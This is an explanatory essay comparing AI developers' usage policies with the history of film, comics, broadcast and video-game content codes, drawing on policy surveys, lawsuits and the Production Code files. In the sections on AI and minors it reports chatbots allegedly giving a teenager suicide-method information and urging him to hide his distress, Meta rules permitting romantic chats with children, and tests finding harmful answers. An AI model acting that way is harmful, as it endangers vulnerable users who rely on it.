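# Voluntary AI Content Codes and the History of Media Self-Censorship

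## What media codes and AI usage policies are

A voluntary code is a set of content rules that an industry or company adopts without being legally required to. In the twentieth century, the American film, broadcasting, comic book and video game industries adopted well-known codes or rating systems. AI developers now publish their own rules, which list what customers may not make or do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a change log that goes back to February 2021, well over a year before the company released ChatGPT.

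Media codes and AI usage policies are both forms of self-regulation, in which an industry does work that would otherwise fall to a government or to nobody. That work includes writing rules, enforcing them by looking for violations and acting on them, and judging whether a given film or customer broke a rule and what happens next. An industry can do all three tasks or only some of them. For instance, a legislature might write the rules and let an industry board apply them. Hollywood's trade association did all three. It adopted the Production Code in 1930, and from 1934 its Production Code Administration (PCA) reviewed scripts and finished films and decided which ones passed. AI companies also do all three, but each does so alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes its own policy, employs a team to monitor use, and decides whose access to cut off.

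| Industry | Body | Years | What it regulated | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, through the PCA from 1934 | 1930–1968 | Scripts and finished films | Age ratings |
| Broadcasting | National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) | Radio 1929–1983, television 1952–1983 | Programmes and advertising | Each network's own standards; shared television age ratings only from 1997 |
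| Comic books | Comics Magazine Association of America | 1954–2011 | Stories, artwork and advertisements | Publishers' own age ratings |
| Video games | Entertainment Software Rating Board | 1994 to the present | Age ratings, content labels and the marketing of games | Still in use |

An age rating sorts content by audience rather than banning it for everyone. The games industry's shared system used age ratings from the start.

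### The documents AI companies publish

AI companies publish several documents that somewhat resemble a content code, but only the usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, binds customers. It does so because it is part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that they form a contract that includes the policy, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* similarly incorporate its usage policies. Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, often write the restrictions into the accompanying licence.

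A model behaviour policy sets out how the model itself should respond. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers can enforce such rules by training the model on human feedback until it tends to refuse certain requests, or by running a filter that catches forbidden outputs. These policies usually cover more than the rules for users. For example, many developers train their models to be polite, but a user who coaxes a rude answer out of one has not broken a rule. Anthropic also tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated the usage policy.

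Companies also make public pledges about their own conduct, either to a government or to the public. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which agreed to report publicly the domains in which use of their models was appropriate or inappropriate. Klyman points out that the commitments did not require a firm to restrict any particular use or to enforce its policy. A company could therefore keep this promise by publishing almost any list of rules, including a very short one.

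Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model, also name uses they did not intend. The cards are not contracts, and a customer does not break the terms of service just by ignoring one.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI policies of autumn 2026

Both companies revised their usage policies in October 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's revision followed eight days later.

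Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains prohibitions for everyone, conditions for risky uses, and some extra guidelines. The prohibitions, which the company calls Universal Usage Standards, come under fifteen headings, each with a list of examples. A film censor of the 1930s would recognise some of the subjects, such as sex acts and the glorification of gore. Most of the headings concern other subjects, such as weapons, critical infrastructure, breaking into computers, surveillance, fraud, deceptive campaigns, and abuse of Anthropic's own platform. Some of the examples are very specific, such as the bans on altering a biological agent to make it spread more easily, putting weapons on a drone, and setting up a network of supposedly unrelated websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat its claims.

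Some risky uses are permitted under certain conditions. These conditions cover eleven areas in which a recommendation could seriously affect someone, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. A landlord may have Claude rank rental applications, but a qualified person with the power to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI played a part. The conditions don't apply to general information, so a website can use Claude to explain tenancy law without having a lawyer check each answer. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review where the law allows. Similar conditions apply where Claude controls hardware that could injure people. Someone must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the limits on its speed or force must not depend on the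 model's output.

The extra guidelines are short. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI, products for minors must meet additional requirements, and customers answer for what their AI agents do. (An agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.)

OpenAI's text is more compact and has five groups of rules:

- "Protect people" covers violence, self-harm, weapons, hacking, gambling for real money and several other subjects.
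- "Respect privacy" deals with profiling, facial recognition and the use of a person's likeness.
- "Keep young people safe" prohibits sexual exploitation of children and lists material that must not reach teenagers.
- "Empower people" forbids fraud, academic dishonesty and political campaigning, and requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes action in areas such as housing or medicine.
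- "Training and developing models" stops customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train a substitute for OpenAI's products.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree on many subjects but differ on sex and politics. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content outright, including erotic chat. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, intimate images made without consent, and anything sexual that involves or reaches minors, but its usage policies contain no general ban on sexual content for adults. OpenAI is stricter on politics. It prohibits campaigning and lobbying as such, while Anthropic's election rules target deception, intimidation and disruption.

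Both companies can adjust their lists. Anthropic may sign contracts with government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customers' legal powers, and OpenAI may grant partners exceptions case by case.

### Klyman's count of 2024

Two companies are a small sample of a whole industry. The widest survey of usage policies, Klyman's, covers the rules of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers were headquartered in the United States, and twelve of the 30 openly released the weights of their main model.

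Klyman built the categories from the policies themselves, going through every policy line by line and listing each distinct use that any developer prohibited, 127 in all. Klyman then checked each policy against the list, scoring it 1 for a category if it mentioned that use in near-identical language and 0 if it did not. This gave a grid of 30 developers by 127 restrictions.

| Prohibited use | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
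|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child sexual abuse material or other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |
| Content that promotes eating disorders | 4 |

Some bans were rarer still. The Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek forbade content that would subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Klyman traces that wording to Chinese regulatory guidance listing 31 risks that developers must prohibit, so these clauses are only partly voluntary. The Israeli company AI21 Labs barred customers from automatically posting its model's text where more than 100 people might see it.

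The lists varied widely in length. Anthropic named 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere 46 each, Perplexity 12, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi 6. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 and other developers 20. Open-weight developers have little means of policing a model that runs on someone else's computer, and Klyman suggests that this may partly explain their longer lists, because a ban is less of a burden when the developer cannot enforce it. Many open developers also reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions, and the average excludes open developers with no policy.

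These counts are based on wording, so they can understate what the policies prohibit. Only seven policies named weapons, but all 30 prohibited illegal content, which covers much of what people would do with a weapon. That general ban also weakens one of Klyman's inferences. More policies named disinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Klyman may be right, but a developer that had already banned illegal content had less need to name child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere, than disinformation, much of which is lawful.

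Klyman also measured agreement between pairs of policies as the share of the 127 categories on which both scored 1 or both scored 0. Anthropic's policy had less than 60 percent agreement with the policy of each other developer whose models Amazon's cloud service distributed. A cloud company that took every policy seriously would have to apply several different sets of rules. Part of the disagreement comes from length alone. A policy with 69 bans cannot match one with 20 on more than 61 percent of the categories, even if the longer policy includes every ban in the shorter one. Two very short policies will always appear similar because both score 0 on most categories.

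The 30 developers were the ones that had policies. Tens of others had none, and Klyman gives seven examples, including xAI's Grok-1 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Meta, Mistral and Databricks each had a usage policy for one model and none for another. So the phrase "the industry's rules" would have been misleading in 2024.

### What has changed since 2024

Klyman's figures are more than two and a half years old, and the two companies above have since changed their policies in several directions.

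Anthropic has loosened its rules on politics. In 2024 it was one of the nine developers that prohibited political content. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the September 2025 revision replaced broad political bans with targeted ones. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November 2026 version ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and removed journalism from the list of high-risk uses. Over the same period, the rules against deception became more detailed. Anthropic says it had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites, and it gathered its scattered rules on the subject into a new section.

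AI agents have led usage policies to cover subjects that hardly belong in a content code. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) addressed hacking and agents, and conditions for physical machinery followed a year later.

OpenAI's approach to military work has changed too. Klyman notes that in January 2024 the company reportedly deleted a line prohibiting use for "military and warfare". The current policy still forbids weapons development, but it allows national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses that OpenAI has reviewed and approved. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as incorporating existing principles. The same update spelled out the ban on training rival models, clarified the protections for teenagers, and began requiring approval for platforms that resell direct access to OpenAI's models.

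AI usage policies change faster than the older codes did. OpenAI's log has fourteen entries in under six years, while the Production Code lasted 38 years, with amendments.

### Where the comparison is weak

Most of the older codes applied across an industry. Rival studios answered to the same PCA, and rival publishers put the same seal on the covers of approved comics. No AI body has a comparable role, and each company can change its policy without asking a competitor. Shared licences are the closest equivalent. Klyman cites more than 3,000 models on the distribution site Hugging Face that used Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its restrictions. Arguments about how trade association members hold one another to shared rules therefore apply poorly to AI, though arguments about how a single powerful firm treats its customers may apply better.

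A film code also applied to finished works or to scripts for them, so an examiner could compare the work with the rules. A usage policy applies to what people do with a general-purpose tool, such as breaking into a hospital's network or rejecting a job applicant on a model's advice, and often there is no work to examine. Anthropic's new rule against sustained and needless cruelty towards its models is perhaps the furthest from the older codes, since it concerns how a user treats the tool. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company will apply the rule only in extreme cases. Usage policies also address dangers that comic books never raised, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, and a rule against that needs a different defence from a rule against vulgar jokes.

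Film studios and comics publishers limited what they themselves made, whereas a usage policy mainly limits the customer. Klyman argues that it shifts responsibility and legal liability from the developer to the user. The model behaviour policy is closer to the Production Code because it restricts the company's own product.

Finally, the famous codes are a selective sample. Campbell's *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999) covers the four industries in the table above, along with children's advertising, news and alcohol advertising. Campbell concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government regulation, and named five factors that may separate success from failure. Even these seven cases leave out a lot, because historians tend to write about codes that were large, long-lived or notorious. Codes that collapsed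 within a year, or worked so quietly that nobody complained, leave few records. Industries that faced the same threats but wrote no code are missing. It is hard to say which way this biases the sample. The four American cases can suggest mechanisms to look for, but they cannot show how likely AI policies are to go the same way. The AI evidence is skewed too, towards companies with long, detailed policies, and in 2024 many developers had no policy to study.

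## The threats that bring a code into being

The American film industry wrote several sets of content rules before it strictly enforced one. Each set followed a threat to the business. The threats changed between 1907 and 1934, and the rules grew stricter when the industry faced several threats at once.

### Film, 1907 to 1934

Chicago began censoring films in 1907, and other cities followed. Pennsylvania, Ohio, Kansas and Maryland set up state boards between 1911 and 1916. In *Show Stoppers*, the historian Koppes describes these boards as a colossal headache for companies that sold the same film nationwide and could not tailor it to each board's taste. The industry's first alternative was a private reviewing board, founded in 1909, which lost influence as some studios refused to take part.

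The Supreme Court then took away the industry's best defence against censorship. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), a film distributor challenged an Ohio law that let a state board approve only "moral, educational or amusing and harmless" films. The Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice McKenna accepted that films might convey ideas but put them in the same class as circuses and other shows, which governments already licensed. He called showing films "a business pure and simple" and said films were "capable of evil", especially because men, women and children watched them together.

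In this ruling, the Court interpreted the free-speech clause of Ohio's constitution, although later accounts often call it a First Amendment ruling. The Court did not apply the First Amendment to the states until 1925, as Paulson (2004) points out in *Regulation through Intimidation*. The practical result was much the same, because a state that threatened to censor films could carry out the threat until the Court gave films constitutional protection in 1952.

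Almost every state legislature considered a censorship bill in the early 1920s, according to a history of the film trade association on the Flinders University Library website. The studios issued thirteen resolutions on content in 1921, but New York created a censorship board anyway. In 1922 the studios formed a new association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general. Antitrust law worried them more than censorship. The Federal Trade Commission had just accused one big company of monopolising the best cinemas, and strict enforcement could have forced the major studios to sell their theatres. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, argues that Hays steered public disputes towards film content partly because concessions there cost the studios less.

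Hays's first big test was a 1922 referendum in Massachusetts on setting up a state censorship board. His association spent an estimated $150,000 opposing it. Theatre employees telephoned their friends, hired workers handed out leaflets near the polls, and Hays circulated a pamphlet so misleading that the campaign had to destroy it. Voters rejected the board by 563,173 to 208,252, or about 73 percent. Koppes notes that no state passed a major censorship law after that. So a credible threat of legislation did not always force the industry to regulate itself, because the industry could sometimes defeat the proposal at the polls.

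Sound made censorship more expensive. A local board could cut a scene from a silent film without much damage, but a cut in an early talking picture ruined the synchronisation. Theatres in places with official censors accounted for more than 60 percent of domestic sales, so studios had good reason to find out in advance what would pass. By 1929 Hays also had new enemies. Protestant newspapers accused his association of putting civic leaders on its payroll, and independent cinema owners, who resented having to buy the big studios' films in packages, said federal regulation was the only way to get decent films. Hays responded to these pressures with the Production Code of 1930.

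Historians disagree about how weak the Code was at first. Thomas Doherty, in Reason's *A Code Is Born*, calls it toothless. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a jury of other studios' producers, who knew they might soon want the same favour. When Joseph Breen took over the Code office in February 1934, he rejected six films in two months, as many as the office had rejected in the previous three years. Two of the producers appealed, and both won. According to the Flinders history, however, the office did apply the Code, and films on the whole became less salacious after 1930. Maltby adds that the Code reduced the cuts made by censor boards by 30 to 50 percent. These accounts are compatible if the office could get changes to most films but could not stop one that a studio badly wanted to release. A few conspicuous films then gave critics enough evidence against the Code.

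The Depression made such films more tempting. Koppes gives figures that fall from 80 million a week in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, labeled as receipts but apparently for attendance. Warner Brothers, which already owed $113 million, lost $14 million in 1932. Sex sold tickets in the big cities, and a studio that made a daring picture kept the profit but shared the blame with the whole industry, so every studio had a reason to break the Code. In September 1932 the departing head of the Code office warned Hays that 24 of the most prominent of the 111 films in production dealt with illicit sex.

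Lost revenue also left the studios vulnerable to a boycott. In April 1934 a committee of Catholic bishops announced that it would recruit a Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films. The trade paper *Variety* guessed that half of the country's 20 million Catholics might enlist. In Philadelphia, Cardinal Dougherty told Catholics to stay away from all films, and some priests stood outside theatres writing down the names of parishioners who went in. Koppes puts the loss at 15 to 20 percent of receipts in neighbourhood theatres. Maltby cites reports of a 40 percent drop, but the lower figure seems safer because the campaign depended on publicity.

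The campaign was also less spontaneous than it looked, because Breen helped Catholic allies plan it while he was working for Hays. Maltby says that Philadelphia was chosen deliberately, because Warner Brothers, the last studio resisting Breen, owned many theatres there. Breen sent studio heads almost daily bulletins about the Legion's activities. Koppes doubts that the Church could have kept up a national boycott for long, and most of the neighbourhood theatres that suffered in Philadelphia belonged to independent owners, who didn't make the films. But the studios were in no position to wait and see how long Catholics would hold out.

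Federal regulation was also a real possibility. By the end of 1932 nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for it. President Roosevelt's New Deal was putting whole industries under binding codes, and in January 1934 the official responsible for film warned Hollywood to expect "plenty of trouble" if it did not act. That June, the association's board abolished the producers' jury and created the PCA, which could withhold approval from finished films.

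The studios gave way because several threats coincided when they could hardly withstand any of them, even though Congress had passed no censorship law and only one city had seen a sizable boycott. According to Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher who helped negotiate the settlement, Hays warned studio heads that the campaign could destroy the business but privately welcomed the campaign. Hays had spent years trying to make the studios follow common rules, and the bishops gave him the leverage to do it.

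### Comics, television and games

Comics publishers had better legal protection than the film studios. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against magazines full of crime stories, and Paulson reports that similar laws in eighteen other states fell as a result. Prosecutors and some local governments still wanted restrictions. Twelve publishers adopted a short code in July 1948, but they produced only a third of the country's comic books, and by 1950 their association had stopped reviewing its members' comics.

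A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comics in April and June 1954. William Gaines, a publisher of horror comics, testified that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic, and *The New York Times* put the exchange on its front page. Comics publishers formed a new association in September and adopted the Comics Code in October.

The senators said repeatedly that they did not want censorship, but the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, whom Paulson quotes, believes they meant from the beginning to frighten the publishers into adopting a code. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's report, *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), lends some support to this view, since it welcomed the new code and warned that if it failed, "other ways and means" of protecting children would be found. After *Winters*, though, it would have been hard to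 write a law that survived in court. The more immediate danger to the publishers was commercial. The artist Carmine Infantino recalled in 2001 that nervous distributors had sent back 90 to 95 percent of the comics they received. This is one man's memory of events almost fifty years earlier, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also connects the code with falling sales.

Television stations needed federal licences, so their position was weaker. In 1951 Senator William Benton proposed a citizens' board that would advise on programming and report to Congress. The resulting fight concerned the business of television as well as indecency. *The Television Code* (Jaramillo, 2018) argues that broadcasters adopted their 1952 code and cleaned up their programmes to protect commercial television's advertising business from reformers who wanted more educational programmes and from supporters of subscription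 television.

In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games and showed clips from *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal body that would oversee ratings if the industry did not produce its own system. The companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994. They had to label violent games but could go on selling them to adults.

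### The research behind the alarms

Critics of film and critics of comics both claimed scientific support. Frances Payne Bolton, an heir to an oil fortune, spent more than $200,000 through the Payne Fund on research into films and children. Psychologists and sociologists produced twelve studies. They found that films could arouse strong emotions and influence attitudes, but that the effect depended on a child's age and social situation. They also found that films mostly reinforced values children already held.

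Few people read the studies. The fund hired a journalist, Henry James Forman, to popularise them, and his *Our Movie-Made Children* (1933) made the findings sound far more alarming. Herbert Blumer, one of the sociologists, had collected young people's accounts of their filmgoing, and Forman picked out the most sensational confessions of crime and sex. These accounts were real, but a teenager who says that a film inspired a burglary may be mistaken or making excuses, and readers cannot tell from selected confessions how common such cases were.

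The evidence against comics was weaker. Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) that crime comics corrupted children, including normal ones. He counted *Superman* as a crime comic, along with stories in which cartoon animals hit each other. More than 90 percent of American children read comics at the time, so under a definition that broad, nearly all children, delinquent or well-behaved, would have counted as readers of crime comics.

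Carol Tilley, a library scholar, examined Wertham's papers after the Library of Congress opened them widely in 2010. Her 2012 article, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes, concluded that Wertham had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives several examples:

- Wertham used a 13-year-old boy's supposed devotion to Batman to link the comic with sexual abuse. In the case notes, the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy involved had previously assaulted him.
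- Quotations from one 15-year-old, Carlisle, appear in the book as the words of what seem to be five different boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films.
- Wertham blamed comics for a girl's truancy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and had trouble reading. She was a colleague's patient, and Wertham had never met her.

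Tilley's discovery came more than half a century too late to affect the Comics Code, but people already had good reasons to doubt Wertham's claims in 1954. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had complained five years earlier that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary reported this criticism and acknowledged that most experts thought comics unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent. It still recommended acting before the research was finished, and wanted publishers to remove anything that might be harmful, even without proof. Better evidence might not have saved the horror comics, because the committee required so little proof of harm.

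Wertham did not get what he wanted either. Tilley explains in Boing Boing (2013) that Wertham opposed outright censorship and wanted government restrictions on selling crime comics to the young. The publishers instead made nearly all comics fit for children, including those that adults read.

### The pressure on AI companies

AI companies had usage policies before Congress took much interest in chatbots. Worries about misuse and reputation are a likelier explanation for the first policies than the threat of legislation, unlike with the film and comics codes.

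AI companies came under political pressure in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Hays, by contrast, had spent years arguing against that kind of government control over films. In July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Unlike the studios in 1934, these companies were growing quickly and faced no serious boycott, and they gave up much less.

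The pressure became more specific when it turned to children. In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared. Two weeks after the story, Meta said that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or engage in romantic talk with teenagers. The leaked rules were a model behaviour policy, so restricting users would not have solved the problem. Hollywood's critics had complained that studios ignored a strict public code, whereas the scandal at Meta was over the written rules themselves.

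Parents had already begun to sue AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and encouraged him to hide his distress from his family. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later, and that November Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

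In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss most of it and said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That leaves AI companies with some of the uncertainty that film companies faced after *Mutual*. But this was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and Garcia was seeking damages for harm already done, not a requirement that each answer be approved in advance.

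### What studies of chatbots and minors show

Research on chatbots has documented dangerous answers better than it has measured their consequences. In a 2025 test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent ChatGPT 60 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful. The group chose prompts likely to produce harmful responses, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary teenager would get one. It does show that the safeguards were unreliable.

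Ryan McBain and colleagues ran a more controlled test, also published in 2025. Clinicians first rated how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide directly. The researchers then put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots generally handled the most and least risky questions as the clinicians would have wished, but were inconsistent on those in between. The test did not involve real teenagers, and it used single questions, whereas the lawsuits concern conversations that lasted for months.

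A randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not how much people used it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. In a separate survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13 percent said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those said it had helped. Their opinion is weak evidence that the advice was good, but anyone estimating harm has to consider that chatbots may also help some young people.

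None of these studies can show how many minors chatbots have injured, or whether young people would be better off without them. The studies also tested models that companies have since replaced.

### How the threats differ

| Case | Law or regulation | Boycott or lost business | Lawsuits over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1934 | State censorship in force, federal regulation under discussion | Catholic boycott during a slump | Little part |
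| Comics, 1954 | Hostile hearings, but *Winters* made a ban difficult | Distributors returned unsold stock | Little part |
| Television, 1951–52 | Benton's bill and dependence on federal licences | Possible competition from subscription television | Little part |
| Games, 1993–94 | Bill for federal oversight of ratings | Some shops removed *Night Trap* | Little part |
| AI, 2023 | Hearings, planned executive order and legislation | No serious boycott | Little part |
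| AI and minors, 2024–25 | Senate investigation and hearings | No comparable loss of users | Suits over teenagers' deaths |

A proposed law threatens every company at once, which gives competitors a reason to write rules together. A boycott can work faster, but it needs an organised group of customers and a business that depends on them. A lawsuit usually targets one company over one product, and that company can respond by changing its own chatbot without waiting for its rivals, roughly as OpenAI and Character.AI did.

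Lawsuits also give companies a reason to write stricter rules for users. When OpenAI answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025, it argued, among other things, that their son Adam had violated its terms of use. Klyman described this shift of responsibility to users in 2024. The Production Code applied only to filmmakers, so a studio could not have blamed its audience for violating it.

### Whether "moral panic" is the right description

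Sociologists call public alarm a "moral panic" when it is far out of proportion to the harm behind it. It is often directed at people or pastimes that respectable society already distrusts. Comics are the clearest case here, because the alarm was enormous, the main witness had doctored his evidence, and most experts did not expect comics to make ordinary children delinquent.

Maltby applies the term to film in the early 1930s, also with good reason. Demands for censorship grew while the Code office was becoming stricter, and some critics openly disliked Jewish studio owners and immigrant audiences. But people could object to what they saw on the screen without believing that it caused crime, so the weakness of the research does not invalidate every complaint. The term fits television less well, since much of that argument was about who should control a new medium and what it should be for.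 As for games, a label needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does, and parents could reasonably want to know what was in *Mortal Kombat* even if it had never made a child violent.

People who argue that AI is another moral panic point first to a familiar sequence of events. A new medium becomes popular with the young, a few terrible cases receive national attention, and politicians hold hearings before researchers know much. There is also a statistical problem much like Wertham's. Once most teenagers use chatbots, many of those who die by suicide will have used one, whether or not it contributed.

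One counterargument is that the harms from chatbots are better documented than those blamed on comic books. Wertham asked readers to trust his account of conversations that nobody else could check. The Raine case rests on saved chat logs, which a court can examine, and Meta confirmed that its guidelines were authentic. A chatbot also replies to one child, sometimes after the child has mentioned suicide, so the link between product and injury is much more direct than it was for a comic book with hundreds of thousands of readers.

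This second argument is persuasive about individual cases and the need for safeguards, but much less persuasive about the scale of the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which at the time meant more than a million people a week. The estimate covers users in general, not only minors, and does not show how many of these people the chatbot helped, made worse, or did not affect.

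## How film, comics, broadcast and game codes were enforced

Adopting a code could quiet an industry's critics for a while, but members then had to obey it, often to their own disadvantage. Film, comics, television and games each had a mark of approval, but what a company lost without it varied greatly.

Film enforcement is the best documented because the PCA kept a file on each picture. According to a Carleton College library guide, these files normally hold letters between the studio and the PCA, internal memos, reports from state censors and a copy of the certificate. Historians can use them to follow a single film through the whole procedure.

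### *The Lady Eve*, from script to seal

*How he (mostly) got away with it* (Bernstein, 2015) uses the PCA's files and Preston Sturges's correspondence to reconstruct the negotiations over *The Lady Eve*, a romantic comedy that Sturges wrote and directed for Paramount. Jean (Barbara Stanwyck), a card cheat working an ocean liner, sets out to swindle Charles Pike, a shy heir, but falls in love with him. Charles leaves her when he learns what she does for a living. In revenge, she visits his family disguised as an English aristocrat, Eve, and marries him.

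A studio first sent the PCA a script, and the PCA had 72 hours to comment. The studio then revised the script, shot the film and submitted the finished version. If the PCA approved it, the studio put the seal on every print. Sturges's first complete script was dated 7 October 1940, and Breen answered on 9 October. On 21 October he wrote again to say he was satisfied with the revised script. He sent no other letters about the film before it received its seal on 26 December.

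Breen's main objection was to five pages in which Charles asks Jean whether they can go down to her cabin. On its private deck, she tells him to kiss her and sinks back on a chaise longue, and the film cuts to a lighted cigarette falling into the moonlit sea. Breen wrote that this suggested "a sex affair" without "the proper compensating moral values", meaning that the plot did not condemn or punish it. He told Paramount to remove the scene, but he also described what might be acceptable. Charles should not mention the cabin, the couple should preferably embrace standing up, and the shot of the cigarette had to be removed.

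Sturges moved the love scene to the bow of the ship. The couple embrace, the picture fades out, and the next shot shows the prow cutting through the water in the morning. An innocent viewer can assume that they said goodnight, while a more worldly one can assume that they spent the night together, especially when Jean later tells Charles she is glad he found her out that morning instead of the night before. The PCA encouraged this kind of ambiguity. Maltby traces the policy to Jason Joy, an earlier head of the Code office, who wanted films to let sophisticated viewers draw conclusions that would escape everyone else. The producer could then deny having put the second meaning there.

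| What Breen objected to | What the finished film kept |
|---|---|
| The love scene on Jean's private deck | An embrace on the bow and a fade-out |
| Jean's remarks that some women were "a little flat" in front or behind | Her commentary on the women, without those remarks |
| "Don't you think we ought to go to bed?" | The line, on the understanding that Stanwyck would not make it suggestive |
| A made-up family history in which Jean seemed to be illegitimate | The story with a divorce added, and a hint that a coachman fathered both Jean and "Eve" |
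| Charles and Jean asking each other's forgiveness | The exchange, because the cabin scene had gone |
| A wedding-night conversation close to a bed | The conversation, still close to the bed |

Breen wrote the word "in" beside some of his demands for cuts, which shows that Paramount had talked him out of them. Bernstein suspects that Sturges wrote the cabin scene expecting to lose it, then gave it up quickly to earn goodwill for other lines. No letter proves this, but Maltby says writers and producers commonly left in material they knew the PCA would cut, hoping to get something else through. The change also improved the story, because in the first script Charles already knew that Jean was a cheat when he slept with her, which made him look much worse.

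The seal did not bind public censors. Chicago, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia passed *The Lady Eve* without cuts, but Kansas, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania demanded them. Bernstein found that most of these cuts involved material Breen had not mentioned. All four states objected to a long scene in which Jean holds Charles close on a chaise longue, strokes his hair and won't let him kiss her. Industry representatives persuaded Ohio to cut only the end of the scene, but Pennsylvania would not compromise. In San Antonio, a city inspector removed most of two scenes and told Breen that they violated his own Code.

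*The Lady Eve* probably kept more than most films did. Sturges was a persuasive negotiator, and Breen was becoming more lenient and so tired that he temporarily resigned a few months later. The review of *His Girl Friday* in 1939 was more routine. Breen asked Columbia to delete the word "lousy" and any suggestion that one character was a prostitute, and he warned that British censors would reject a character who seemed insane. Five days later he met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks, and they settled the remaining problems amicably, agreeing that the condemned man would be "a confused soul" instead.

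Other projects never reached the bargaining stage. Breen rejected Universal's *Killers on Parole* in 1935 and warned that any story remotely like it would be rejected too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Censorship?*, four studios abandoned plans to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice* over 11 years. The files also don't record scenes that writers never wrote because they knew the rules, so a history based on successful negotiations is likely to make the PCA look milder than it was.

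### Why the studios obeyed

Breen had less formal power than his letters implied. Bob Pondillo writes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia that no script could go into production without Breen's consent, but Maltby explains that the PCA's comments on scripts were only advisory, and that its one real power was to refuse a seal to the finished film. The making of *Casablanca* supports Maltby, because it shows that a studio could ignore Breen's advice, though it risked having to reshoot. Doherty, in *Here's Looking at You, Casablanca*, quotes the producer, Hal Wallis, who recalled that Warner Brothers filmed Rick shooting the Nazi Major Strasser before Breen had approved the scene. In that version Rick killed Strasser in cold blood, and the studio had to shoot the whole scene again with Strasser raising his gun first.

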